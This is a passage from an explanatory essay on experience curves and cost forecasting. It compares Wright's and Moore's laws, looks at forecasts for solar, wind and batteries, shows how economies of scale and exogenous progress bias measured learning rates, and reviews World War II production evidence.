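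If the logarithm of the future price follows a normal distribution with variance V, the mean price is e^(V/2) times the median. In the solar example, V is about 0.70 by 2030, so the median is 11 cents but the mean is about 15 cents. Farmer and Lafond chose to forecast the median, the price that is equally likely to prove too high or too low. The mean is better for budgeting, because a planner who uses the median will overstate the savings.

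Forecasts of the cost of making a technology competitive were much worse than forecasts of its price. Alberth calculated the extra money that buyers would have to spend before a technology became as cheap as its rival. For Brazilian ethanol, the forecast was wrong by more than a factor of ten until buyers had spent about 70% of the eventual total. The forecast for combined-cycle gas plants was also wrong by a factor of ten or more in some periods, although price forecasts two doublings ahead had been between 18% too low and 10% too high. Electricity from these plants became only about 22% cheaper over 16 years, so price errors of 10% to 18% could greatly change the production needed to match the rival's price.

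### Why time predicts almost as well as production

In these tests, cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than time did. Nagy and colleagues found Wright's law slightly more accurate than Moore's at long horizons. Lafond and colleagues found the same small advantage, even though their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

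This is because, as Sahal pointed out, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with an annual decline of b × r when the logarithm of cumulative production increases by a constant r each year, as it roughly did in most of their data. For solar modules, b × r is 0.1209, and the annual decline estimated directly from prices is 0.1213. The two laws' central forecasts are therefore almost identical, and so are their error bands.

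Lafond and colleagues also derive an approximation for how much smoother cumulative production is than annual output. If the growth of annual output averages g in logarithms and varies with standard deviation s, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of about

s × √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 when g is small. At average growth of 0.10 a year, fluctuations in cumulative production are only about 22% as large as those in annual output. Wright's law can thus draw on little information that the calendar does not already provide.

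A technology whose growth changes sharply would be a much better test of Wright's law against Moore's law. If growth in the solar example slows to 15% a year, Wright's law gives a price of 33 cents in 2030, while Moore's law still gives 11 cents. The past data contain few such cases. Nagy and colleagues note that annual output rarely fell by much for any technology in their database. Despite the near-tie, the choice of law may therefore still matter when demand surges or collapses.

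Not every study has found the two methods nearly tied. Lafond and colleagues report that a 2008 article by Alberth found experience curves far better than a time trend, but their own comparison covers many more technologies and is the stronger evidence. They recommend Moore's law as the simpler choice if growth is likely to continue as before. They recommend Wright's law for judging policies that would change production, provided that production actually reduces cost, which a good forecasting record cannot establish.

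Adding predictors did not improve the forecasts. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula using both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, so they left it out of the final comparison. A formula using both annual and cumulative output did poorly at long horizons. Goddard's law, which uses annual output alone, was significantly worse at short horizons but not much worse overall. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that economies of scale are important as well as learning.

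### Forecasts for solar, wind and batteries

Way and colleagues applied the distributional method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They first tested it on past data, using the deployment that followed each forecast date. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% bands. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record is short and volatile, but the bands were much wider.

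They contrasted these results with earlier projections from the large energy and climate models that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 2,905 scenarios from nine modelling teams, the investment cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6% a year in every scenario. The actual cost fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected decline would bring the cost down to 77% of its original level, while the actual decline brought it down to 20%. Extending solar's long-run decline of about 10% a year would have given 35%, which is still too high but far closer.

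This comparison is somewhat unfair to the modellers, who had to forecast deployment and underestimated it, whereas the hindcasts used the actual figures. But Way and colleagues also point to a Wright's law forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, that was much more accurate than the model projections of the time.

They attribute much of the models' error to built-in limits. Many models set a floor cost, below which a technology's price cannot fall, and cap how fast deployment can grow. Without such limits, a model that minimizes cost may install solar panels faster than anyone could build them. Actual solar costs have repeatedly dropped below the floors. Other methods have instead underestimated costs. Alberth quotes Schaeffer's judgement that engineering studies of future costs had "always been far too optimistic", and Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were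 too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Way and colleagues compared three paths for the energy system. In the fastest, solar, wind and batteries keep growing for about a decade at somewhat below their long-run rates, and the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050. They estimate a 95% probability that solar electricity on this path would cost between roughly $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They also estimate an 80% chance that this path would cost less overall than continuing with fossil fuels. The expected savings are about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%.

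These figures assume that the world follows the given deployment path. They also come from curves that combine the effects of scale and experience. Way and colleagues reached similar main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with Moore's law, so the case for a fast transition does not depend entirely on production lowering costs.

Their data end in about 2020. Battery prices have since kept falling at least as fast as the long-run trend they report, about 10% a year. The figures given earlier, $181 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 and $74 in 2025, imply a fall of about 12% a year even before adjusting for inflation, although they come from different sources and the fall in the final year was only 5%. This is a rough check, and a proper test would put actual production since 2020 into the forecast equation and see whether prices stayed within the bands. Solar is harder to judge from a few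 years of data. Way and colleagues note that material shortages raised its costs in the mid-2000s and again around the time they were writing.

Researchers have not settled how forecasts should treat floor costs. Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for them and left them out. In a thesis from the same Oxford group, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) forecasts the components of national electricity costs separately and concludes that solar will probably get cheaper but wind may soon reach a floor. In these forecasts, solar costs converge across countries, while wind costs still vary almost tenfold because some places are much windier than others. A global curve for wind could therefore be a poor guide to costs in any one country.

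Baumgärtner also examined recent models that predict when the growth of solar and wind will level off, and found that many of their results were not robust. Global deployment of both had not departed significantly from exponential growth, and there was no reliable sign of when it would. The growth of production is therefore a major uncertainty in forecasting cost at a given date, even if the learning rate is right.

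## Why can a surge in production make the estimated learning rate too high?

When demand rises quickly, annual output grows faster than cumulative production, because the cumulative total includes earlier years of lower output. If higher annual output itself lowers unit cost, cost can fall by more with each doubling of cumulative production than it did before. An analyst who compares cost with cumulative production alone will then estimate a higher learning rate, even though learning has not sped up. The extra savings come from scale, and they stop increasing once annual output stops growing.

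The size of this effect depends on the strength of economies of scale. If they are weak, a surge can even lower the measured learning rate.

### Where economies of scale come from

Some economies of scale are geometric. *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2019) explains them with Galileo's square-cube law: when an object grows without changing shape, its surface area grows with the two-thirds power of its volume. The material in a tank depends mostly on its surface area, while the amount it can process depends on its volume. Doubling the volume multiplies the surface area by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so each litre of capacity needs about 21% less wall material.

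Whole plants follow a similar rule. In Hirschmann's version, for example, the cost of a process plant rises in proportion to its capacity to the power of 0.7. *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (Process Engineering, 2000) puts the exponent usually between 0.6 and 0.75.

The same geometry also limits growth in size. In AIChE's example, a giant 20 times as tall as a person would be 400 times as strong but 8,000 times as heavy. A very large vessel or turbine likewise needs thicker walls or stronger materials, which reduces the saving. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the exponent from historical costs instead of deriving it from geometry.

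Fixed costs can also make the estimated learning rate too high, because a surge in production spreads them over more units. Suppose a factory spends $10 million a year on its building, machines and management, and $30 per unit on materials and energy. At 200,000 units a year, each unit costs $80. At 500,000 units, it costs $50, even if nobody has changed the product or the process.

Larger output also makes automation worthwhile. A machine that costs $1 million and saves $2 of labour per unit pays for itself after 500,000 units, which may take a small factory ten years and a large one a few months. Workers in a large plant can also specialise. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) lists this among the reasons larger solar factories have lower unit costs, along with larger machines and the spreading of fixed costs.

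Finally, large buyers get better prices. *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing* (Goodrich, Powell and colleagues, 2013) modelled a Chinese factory making 2,000 megawatts of solar modules a year and an American one making 500, which were typical sizes in 2012. It assumed that the larger factory paid 10% less for most materials. The larger factory also kept its machines busier and needed less labour per module. Together, these advantages were worth $0.08 per watt, compared with the $1.19 per watt the American factory had to charge to earn an adequate return.

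Rapid growth in demand can bring much larger factories. In Kavlak and colleagues' data, the typical solar factory grew from about 13 megawatts a year in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012, or about 48% a year. Goodrich and colleagues report that the whole industry grew at a similar rate, 52% a year, over roughly the same decade.

### A cost function with experience, scale and time

Arce (2014), in *Experience, Learning, and Returns to Scale*, calls the resulting error omitted-variable bias. Scale affects cost and tends to grow with experience, so when a regression omits scale, the estimated effect of experience includes the effect of scale.

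A formula for the bias requires a cost function that includes both. Lafond and colleagues derive one in their study of wartime production, starting from a standard production function:

Q = A × K^θ × L^φ, with A = Z^b × e^(at)

Q is current output, K is capital and L is labour. Productivity, A, rises with cumulative production, Z, and with time, t, at a rate of exogenous progress, a. The sum of the exponents on capital and labour, s = θ + φ, measures returns to scale. Doubling both inputs doubles output if s is 1, and multiplies it by 2^1.1, or about 2.14, if s is 1.1.

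The cost function follows in three steps:

1. Producing Q requires a quantity of inputs proportional to (Q/A)^(1/s), provided that the firm chooses the cheapest mix.
2. If wages and the price of capital stay constant, total cost is proportional to the same quantity. Dividing by Q gives unit cost: c = constant × Q^(1/s − 1) × A^(−1/s).
3. Substituting for A and taking natural logarithms gives

log c = constant − (a/s)t − (b/s) log Z + (1/s − 1) log Q

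The second term on the right is exogenous progress, the third is experience and the last is scale. The scale term disappears when s = 1. When s = 1.1, its coefficient is −0.091, so doubling current output lowers unit cost by 6.1% even if Z and t stay the same.

The coefficient on experience is b/s rather than b. Higher productivity lets a firm make the same output with fewer inputs, but when returns to scale are increasing, using fewer inputs also loses some of the advantage of size.

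Now suppose that output has long grown at a constant rate g. Cumulative production is then Q/g, as Nordhaus shows, so log Z and log Q both rise by g each year. The yearly change in log cost is

−a/s − (b/s)g + (1/s − 1)g

An analyst who compares cost with cumulative production alone divides this by the growth of log Z, which is g, and reverses the sign:

measured exponent = a/(sg) + b/s + (1 − 1/s)

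Only b/s comes from experience. The first term is the exogenous progress that occurs while log Z grows by one unit. The last term is the effect of scale, which does not depend on g because, under steady growth, output doubles whenever experience doubles.

Here is an example with s = 1.1, b = 0.15, a = 0.02 and g = 0.25. All rates are continuous, so a growth rate of 0.25 means output rises about 28% a year.

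- Exogenous progress contributes 0.02/(1.1 × 0.25) = 0.073.
- Experience contributes 0.15/1.1 = 0.136.
- Scale contributes 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091.

The measured exponent of 0.300 gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.300), or 18.8%. The experience term alone gives a partial learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.136), or 9.0%, which is less than half the measured rate even before any surge.

A learning rate of 18.8% gives the right forecast if output keeps growing at 0.25 a year, because scale and exogenous progress continue to add the same amount to the cost reduction from each doubling of cumulative output. But it is too high as an estimate of how much extra experience alone would reduce cost, and it will give wrong forecasts once growth changes.

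Nordhaus has a similar formula without a separate scale term. It reduces to h/g + b, where h is exogenous progress, which he defines broadly to include economies of scale. Treating scale as part of a constant h is harmless under steady growth but misleading during a surge, because savings from scale speed up with output while other exogenous progress continues at its old pace.

(All of this takes demand as given. In practice, lower prices also raise demand, as in the example in Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, where each 20% price cut doubles sales.)

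### A three-year surge and the years after it

Suppose that the growth rate of output in the example suddenly rises from 0.25 to 0.60 a year, or about 82% a year, and stays there for three years. Setting output at the start to 1 makes cumulative production 1/0.25 = 4. After three years:

- Output is e^(0.60 × 3) = 6.05, so log Q has risen by 1.80.
- Cumulative production is 4 + (6.05 − 1)/0.60 = 12.42, so log Z has risen by log(12.42/4) = 1.133.

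Output has grown sixfold, while cumulative production has only tripled. If output then stays at 6.05 for another three years, cumulative production reaches 12.42 + 3 × 6.05 = 30.57, and log Z rises by another 0.901.

The table applies the cost function to both periods and, for comparison, to three years of the earlier steady growth. The first six rows are in natural logarithms, and small differences are due to rounding.

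| | Steady growth | Surge | Flat output after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in log Q | 0.750 | 1.800 | 0 |
| Rise in log Z | 0.750 | 1.133 | 0.901 |
| Cost reduction from exogenous progress | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Cost reduction from experience | 0.102 | 0.154 | 0.123 |
| Cost reduction from scale | 0.068 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Total reduction in log cost | 0.225 | 0.373 | 0.177 |
| Fall in cost over three years | 20% | 31% | 16% |
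| Annual rate of decline | 7.2% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Measured exponent | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.197 |
| Measured learning rate | 18.8% | 20.4% | 12.8% |

The surge raises the annual rate of cost decline by more than half but the measured learning rate by less than two percentage points. Part of the faster decline comes from faster growth in experience, which an experience curve accounts for. But the curve doesn't account for scale. The logarithm of output grows 1.6 times as fast as that of experience, which raises the contribution of scale to the measured exponent from 0.091 to 0.144. Each doubling of experience also takes less time and so includes less exogenous progress, which lowers the contribution of exogenous progress from 0.073 to 0.048 and leaves a net increase of 0.029 in the exponent.

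The choice of method matters more once growth ends. Forecasts for the three flat years compare with the actual fall in cost as follows:

| Basis of the forecast | Fall in cost over three flat years |
|---|---|
| Annual rate of decline during the surge | 31% |
| Learning rate measured during the surge | 26% |
| Learning rate measured before the surge | 24% |
| Partial learning rate alone | 12% |
| Full cost function (actual fall) | 16% |

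Extrapolating the cost trend from the surge over time gives the worst forecast. The experience curve does better because it accounts for slower growth in cumulative production, but its forecast is still too optimistic by about ten points. Most of that error would have occurred without the surge, since the learning rate measured beforehand already included savings from growing scale. The partial learning rate gives a forecast that is too pessimistic because it leaves out exogenous progress, which continues when output is flat.

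Pratama and colleagues similarly warn that a model of power plant costs based on cumulative capacity alone can underestimate cost reductions while units are getting bigger and overestimate them when units are close to their maximum size.

The effect on the learning rate is also strongest early in a surge. In the example, the rate measured each year is 23.3% in the first year, 20.3% in the second and 18.5% in the third, which is slightly below its old level. Over the same years, the annual rate of cost decline rises from 10.7% to 11.7% and then 12.6%. Cumulative production grows slowly at first because the existing stock is large, then faster as the new, bigger years make up more of the total. If output could grow at 0.60 a year forever, log Z would eventually grow at 0.60 too. The measured exponent would then settle at 0.258 and the learning rate at 16.4%, lower than before the surge, although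 cost would be falling by about 14% a year.

A longer record reduces the effect. If 12 years of steady growth come before the three-year surge, the endpoints of the whole record give a learning rate of 19.2%. Using only the latest few years therefore distorts the rate more than using the whole record.

### When a surge lowers the measured rate

Without economies of scale, s = 1 and the measured exponent under steady growth is a/g + b. In the example this is 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23, or a learning rate of 14.7%. During the surge, three years of exogenous progress reduce log cost by 0.06 while log Z rises by 1.133. Exogenous progress therefore contributes 0.053 to the exponent instead of 0.08, so the exponent falls to 0.203 and the measured learning rate to 13.1%.

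Cost still falls faster, by 7.4% a year instead of 5.6%. The learning rate drops because the doublings come faster but exogenous progress does not speed up.

Whether a surge raises or lowers the measured rate therefore depends on whether the extra scale outweighs the missing time. If T is the length of the surge in years, and ΔQ and ΔZ are the increases in log Q and log Z, the measured rate rises when

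(s − 1) × (ΔQ/ΔZ − 1) > a × (1/g − T/ΔZ)

The experience exponent b does not appear in the condition because it contributes the same amount before and during the surge. In the example, the condition is (s − 1) × 0.589 > 0.02 × 1.351, so s must be greater than about 1.046. The following table repeats the calculation for several values of s, keeping a, b and the growth rates the same.

| Returns to scale, s | Partial learning rate | Measured, steady growth | Measured, surge |
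|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.9% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.05 | 9.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| 1.10 | 9.0% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| 1.20 | 8.3% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The solar studies give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Kavlak and colleagues assume that a module's electricity, labour, maintenance and depreciation costs fall with the 0.27 power of the plant's annual output, so doubling the plant's size reduces them by 17%. These costs made up about 35% of a module's cost in 2012, so each doubling reduces the total cost by about 6%, which corresponds to s = 1.1. The estimate is based on a comparison of only two plant sizes in a 1997 study, and the calculation leaves out discounts on materials.

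Goodrich and colleagues' figures suggest weaker economies of scale, even though they include such discounts. Making the factory four times as large saves $0.08 out of $1.19, or about 3.4% per doubling, which corresponds to an s of about 1.05. At that value, the surge in the example barely changes the measured learning rate. But the measured rate is still far above the partial one and would be a poor guide to costs after growth had stopped.

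Both estimates concern the size of a single factory. A surge may also lead suppliers to build larger plants, which would make the total effect of scale stronger. But if manufacturers respond by building more factories of the old size, industry output grows without any saving from larger plants. An analyst who uses industry output for Q will then attribute too much of the fall in cost to plant size.

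Increasing unit size too quickly can also cancel the cost advantage of larger units. Pratama and colleagues define the maximum size that makers can reach without a cost penalty as the previous size plus a fixed amount for each doubling in the number of units built. They estimate this amount at 2.2 megawatts for onshore wind turbines, so makers of 3-megawatt turbines who doubled the number they had built could move up to 5.2 megawatts without the penalty. In the model, an 8-megawatt turbine would cost the same per kilowatt as a 5.2-megawatt one, because the penalty offsets the additional economies of scale. If makers achieved a surge in production by jumping to much larger units, they would therefore save less than the cost function predicts.

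Larger units also provide fewer chances to learn. In another example, Pratama and colleagues compare two ways of building 1,000 megawatts, assuming a starting cost of $100 per kilowatt and equally strong effects of learning and scale. Building a thousand 1-megawatt units lowers the cost to $6 through repetition alone. Moving straight to 125-megawatt units lowers it to $14 through size, and building eight of them lowers it to the same $6. An analyst who sees only the total capacity could not tell which of these had happened. Yet the first industry could still try making its units larger, while the second might already be near the largest size that works.

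### Gains in level and changes in trend

Doubling a factory's size lowers unit cost once, and its owner has to double the size again to get another saving of the same percentage. The surge therefore moves cost to a lower level, but the trend after it depends on how fast output and experience continue to grow.

At the end of the surge in the main example, cost is about 14% lower than it would have been with steady growth. Scale accounts for nearly two-thirds of this gap and experience for the rest. Suppose demand now falls from 6.05 to 2.12 units a year, the level it would have reached without the surge, and then grows at 0.25 as before. What happens to cost depends on whether the industry keeps its savings from scale.

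If it loses them all, cost rises by 10% but is still about 5% lower than without the surge, because the industry keeps the experience of making 3.9 extra units. Ten years later, cost is only about 0.5% lower, because the extra 3.9 units add little to the cumulative production of about 103 units that the industry would have reached without the surge.

If the industry keeps all its savings from scale, cost stays 14% lower at first. But manufacturers already have plants big enough for an output of 6.05, so they gain nothing more from scale until output returns to that level, which takes 4.2 years. During that time, cost falls by 4.4% a year instead of 7.2%, and the measured learning rate is about 15%. By the end, cost is only 2% below the path without a surge. The surge brought the savings forward by several years but didn't permanently speed up progress. An analyst who measured the learning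 rate only after the surge would estimate it too low, and might conclude that the technology was running out of improvements.

A fall in output can reverse the savings even if the factories remain. If the factory described earlier sells 200,000 units a year instead of 500,000, its unit cost rises from $50 back to $80, because its $10 million of fixed costs is spread over fewer units. With s = 1.1, the cost function predicts a rise of only 9% for the same fall in output, because its derivation assumes that the firm can adjust its capital as well as its labour. A firm with a new factory and few orders cannot adjust its capital quickly. The problem is serious for batteries. The consulting firm BCG stresses the importance of keeping cell factories busy because equipment depreciation is a large part of the cost of turning materials into cells.

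An industry is more likely to keep its savings if it closes small or old plants and runs the large ones full. It then keeps the geometric advantages of large equipment and still spreads its fixed costs over many units. Discounts on materials may shrink, since they depend on how much each buyer still orders.

Wartime production gives mixed evidence on what happens when output falls. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, but Lafond and colleagues report that labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, as expected if experience mattered more than current output. Mishina, however, found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when production was scaled down. Both findings concern labour, so they leave out the cost of idle buildings and machines, through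 which a fall in demand would raise unit cost most directly.

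## Can the effect of experience be told apart from scale, demand and the passage of time?

The surge example in the previous section splits the fall in cost exactly into experience, scale and exogenous progress because it assumes the size of each effect. An analyst with real records has to estimate these effects, which is hard because in most records production, experience and time all rise together. The most useful evidence comes from American factories in the Second World War, where output rose and fell for military reasons. Experience did lower costs there, but allowing for the passage of time reduced the measured exponent by between a seventh and nearly half.

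### Why ordinary records mix the causes

Falling costs can increase production, whereas an experience curve treats production as the cause and cost as the effect. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so experience grows faster in years when costs happen to fall. Lafond and colleagues describe a simulation by Thompson in which production had no effect on cost, which depended only on time and on shocks that lasted several periods. Regressions on experience still showed an effect because demand responded to price.

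Omitting other causes from the regression also inflates the estimated effect of experience, as the previous section showed for scale. The simplest way to allow for exogenous progress is to add a time trend.

The time trend in cost is hard to estimate because log experience also rises at a nearly steady rate. Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 every year while the logarithm of experience rises by 0.25. Exogenous progress of 0.10 a year with no learning fits these figures perfectly. So does an experience exponent of 0.4 with no exogenous progress, or an exponent of 0.2 with exogenous progress of 0.05 a year. The predictions of these three explanations differ only when the growth rate of experience changes. In a year when log experience rises by just 0.05, the predicted falls in log cost are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.06, respectively.

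Real data are less smooth, so a regression does give an answer, but an imprecise one. If two predictors have a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.8 makes it 1.7 times as large, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it seven times as large. Estimates then vary widely when the analyst changes the model or the sample. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of renewable energy by Papineau in which adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. In a study of defects at a car plant by Levitt, List and Syverson, the coefficients on experience and time had opposite signs in weekly data but not in the larger set of daily data.

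### Nordhaus's model of the bias

Nordhaus worked out what an analyst will measure when demand responds to price and some progress is exogenous. The model has two equations. The first gives the yearly fall in log cost, p, when cumulative production grows at rate g:

p = h + b × g

Here h is exogenous progress and b is the true experience exponent. Price falls at the same rate as cost. The second equation gives the growth of demand:

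g = ε × p + z

The price elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and z is the growth in demand that would occur at a constant price, for example because the population is growing. Substituting each equation into the other gives

p = (h + b × z) / (1 − ε × b)

g = (ε × h + z) / (1 − ε × b)

An analyst who attributes the whole fall in cost to experience divides p by g:

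measured exponent = (h + b × z) / (ε × h + z)

Subtracting b leaves the bias:

bias = h × (1 − ε × b) / (ε × h + z)

In Nordhaus's example, the price elasticity of demand is 1, exogenous progress is 0.01 a year and demand would grow by 0.04 a year at a constant price. If there is no learning, the measured exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which looks like a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured exponent is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the analyst would report a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%.

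The bias is zero when h is zero. When h is positive, the bias is upward if ε × b is less than 1. Nordhaus's working paper and his later summary for a National Academies workshop both reverse this inequality. They state that elasticities below 4 should make ε × b greater than 1, but with an exponent of 0.25 they make it less than 1. The error does not affect his conclusion. The model has steady growth only if ε × b is below 1. Above that value, a 1% price cut would raise sales enough to cut the price by more than another 1%, and this cycle would continue without limit.

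Elastic demand makes the bias smaller in Nordhaus's model. If buyers ignored the price, the measured exponents in the example would be 0.25 and 0.50 instead of 0.2 and 0.4. When buyers respond to lower prices, output grows faster, which spreads the same exogenous progress over more doublings. Reverse causation biases the estimate through temporary shocks to cost, as in Thompson's simulation, and Nordhaus's model has no shocks.

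### Tests on American industries

Nordhaus first tried the regression on productivity in the whole American non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. With experience as the only predictor, the exponent was 0.278, a plausible learning rate of about 18%. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, a learning rate of 77%. The second estimate fits the same history only if costs would have risen by roughly 7% a year without learning, which makes no sense. The errors in the first regression were also strongly correlated from one year to the next (0.89).

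He then estimated exponents for 34 industries, using records that began in 1947 or 1959. He measured the fall in cost by comparing each industry's product price with its average hourly earnings. Without a time trend, the exponents ranged from −0.15 to 10.1, with a median of 1.16. Only four were between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. Adding a time trend changed the exponents so much that the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.009. Four of the new exponents were above 20 or below −20.

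Slow growth probably explains many of the high values, as it did for milk's exponent of 2.59. The sample included farming, retailing and rail transport, and few forecasters would fit an experience curve to these industries, so the test is harsher than one on solar panels or batteries would be. Fast growth reduces the bias from exogenous progress, but it does not make experience easier to separate from time.

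### What the error does to energy models

Overestimating the exponent matters most in models used to choose between technologies. If production lowers later costs, the true cost of one more unit is its current cost minus the discounted value of the savings it brings. Nordhaus calculated this total marginal cost over 200 years, setting current cost at 1. With an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% a year, it was 0.49 when output grew 3% a year and 0.61 when output grew 10%. If all progress were exogenous, an extra unit would bring no savings and its true cost would be 1. A model with an exponent of 0.2 would then understate the marginal cost by 51% or 39%, and would be biased towards the technology whose learning rate was most overestimated.

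The direction of this error is more certain than its size. In Nordhaus's table, marginal cost is almost the same at a discount rate of 10% as at 5%, although heavier discounting should make later savings worth less. A simple formula also gives smaller errors. One extra unit adds a fraction 1/Y to experience when cumulative production is Y, which lowers unit cost by a fraction b/Y. If annual output is Q, the saving that year equals b × Q/Y of one unit's cost, and under steady growth Q/Y is g. Adding up the discounted savings gives

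saving as a share of current cost = b × g / (r + h + b × g)

where r is the discount rate. With the same exponent and discount rate and no exogenous progress, the saving is 11% at 3% growth and 29% at 10% growth. It can be larger for a technology with very little production behind it, because one more unit then adds proportionally more to experience.

### Why the war helps

To separate the causes, an analyst needs changes in production that do not result from changes in cost. One approach is to use instruments, variables such as subsidies that shift demand without directly affecting production cost. Lafond and colleagues instead used World War II as the source of such changes.

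American defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, mostly because of battlefield needs. In 1940, the government's criteria for placing contracts included price. By March 1942, the War Production Board had reduced them to three: fast delivery, keeping the best facilities for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Planners also could not buy more of whatever had become cheap, because an army needs aircraft, ships, trucks and ammunition together.

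Cost still had some influence. The government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient firm could hope for more orders. But the contracts gave firms little reason to economise, since officials renegotiated them after the work was done and usually allowed a profit of 5% to 13%.

The war also weakened the link between experience and time. Output rose steeply, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945, so experience grew quickly at first and slowly later. The correlation between log experience and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 in Lafond and colleagues' three datasets. In Lieberman's earlier study of the chemical industry, the correlations between predictors all exceeded 0.90.

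The first dataset has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, five for types of ship, and 23 for Ford products such as trucks, jeeps and tank engines. The second has unit costs for 523 military products at two dates each, mostly in 1942 and 1945. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third has ten monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches from January 1942 to August 1945. The main regression uses only seven of the ten, because some are totals of others and because prices rose in the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods.

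### How much of the decline came from experience

Lafond and colleagues related changes in log cost to changes in log experience, first alone and then with a time trend. They divided the monthly time trend by the average monthly fall in log cost to get the share of the decline due to exogenous progress. The learning rates below are converted from their exponents.

| Dataset | Measured learning rate | Partial learning rate, with time trend | Monthly fall in log cost | Monthly time trend | Share due to time trend |
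|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16.1% | 14.0% | 0.066 | 0.022 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 6.6% | 3.7% | 0.008 | 0.004 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12.3% | 7.1% | 0.008 | 0.004 | 54% |

Adding the time trend reduced the exponent by 14% for labour hours and by 44% in each of the other two datasets. In the published version (2022), Lafond and colleagues conclude that exogenous progress and experience both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". The evidence is strongest for labour hours and weakest for contract prices, where neither the experience effect nor the time trend was statistically significant when the regression included both.

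This is good evidence that a large rise in orders can lower costs, but it does not show how, because experience here stands for everything that grew with a product's output, including any research that depended on sales. It also does not show that every product responds. The estimated exponents varied widely, and Lafond and colleagues expect a demand stimulus to work only for products with a favourable record.

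The time trend may not be entirely exogenous. A trend of 0.022 a month means that labour hours would have fallen by about 23% a year without any experience. Nordhaus put the trend in American business productivity at about 1% a year, and general technical progress is unlikely to have reached 23% during the war. New machinery, government research and better organisation probably account for much of the trend, and some of them were responses to wartime demand. If so, the share due to experience understates how much wartime orders reduced costs.

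### Little sign of an effect from current output

Lafond and colleagues also added current monthly output to the regression, using the cost function with scale from the previous section. With experience and time held constant, doubling output lowered labour hours by only 0.7%, and raised unit costs by 0.6% and contract prices by 0.4%. With returns to scale of 1.1, the higher of the two rough estimates for solar factories, doubling output would have lowered cost by 6.1%. Even the largest fall in labour hours within the 95% range was only about 1.6%.

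Errors in the output records are unlikely to have hidden a large effect. Hours per unit are total hours divided by output, so overstating a month's output also understates its hours per unit, which makes economies of scale look stronger than they were. When Lafond and colleagues used the previous month's output to correct for this, doubling output still changed labour hours by less than 2%.

The result counts against a large effect of scale in wartime factories. In the surge example, returns to scale had to exceed about 1.046 for a surge to raise the measured learning rate, and these estimates are below that. But monthly output is a better measure of how busy a factory is than of how large it is. A firm that built a big plant in 1941 and first ran it at full capacity in 1943 had the advantages of large equipment throughout. The regression would attribute savings from such plants partly to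 time and partly to experience. The result is therefore better evidence about running factories harder than about replacing small factories with large ones, which is how solar and battery makers have grown.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Much of the uncertainty concerns production before the war. Lafond and colleagues assumed a fixed ratio of earlier to wartime output for each type of product: about a fifth for aircraft, almost two for trucks and close to zero for tanks. Their main results apply these ratios to unit costs and contract prices but not to labour hours. *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) repeats the analysis with other values. For contract prices, halving or doubling the assumed earlier production barely changes the conclusion. If earlier production had been only a twentieth of the assumed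 level, the time trend would explain the entire fall in prices. Lafond and colleagues consider such an error implausible, and conclude that the time trend's share could not reasonably exceed about 70%.

The choice of regression matters too. The figures below are for labour hours, the dataset with the most observations. The shares in all rows except the first and last are calculated from the published coefficients.

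| Regression for labour hours | Experience exponent | Monthly time trend | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes (main result) | 0.217 | 0.022 | 33% |
| Levels | 0.304 | 0.004 | 6% |
| Changes, with the previous month's experience | 0.109 | 0.036 | 55% |
| Changes, with experience that fades over time | About 0.20 | About 0.03 | 46% |

The third row uses experience at the end of the previous month because workers may need time to apply what they have learned. The fourth assumes that a plant keeps 91% of its experience from one month to the next, the rate that fits best. In two further regressions in levels that allowed for correlated errors, the time trend changed sign, which would mean that hours rose whenever experience stayed constant. Experience has some estimated effect in all these versions, but the phrase "roughly similar proportions" covers a wide range of estimates.

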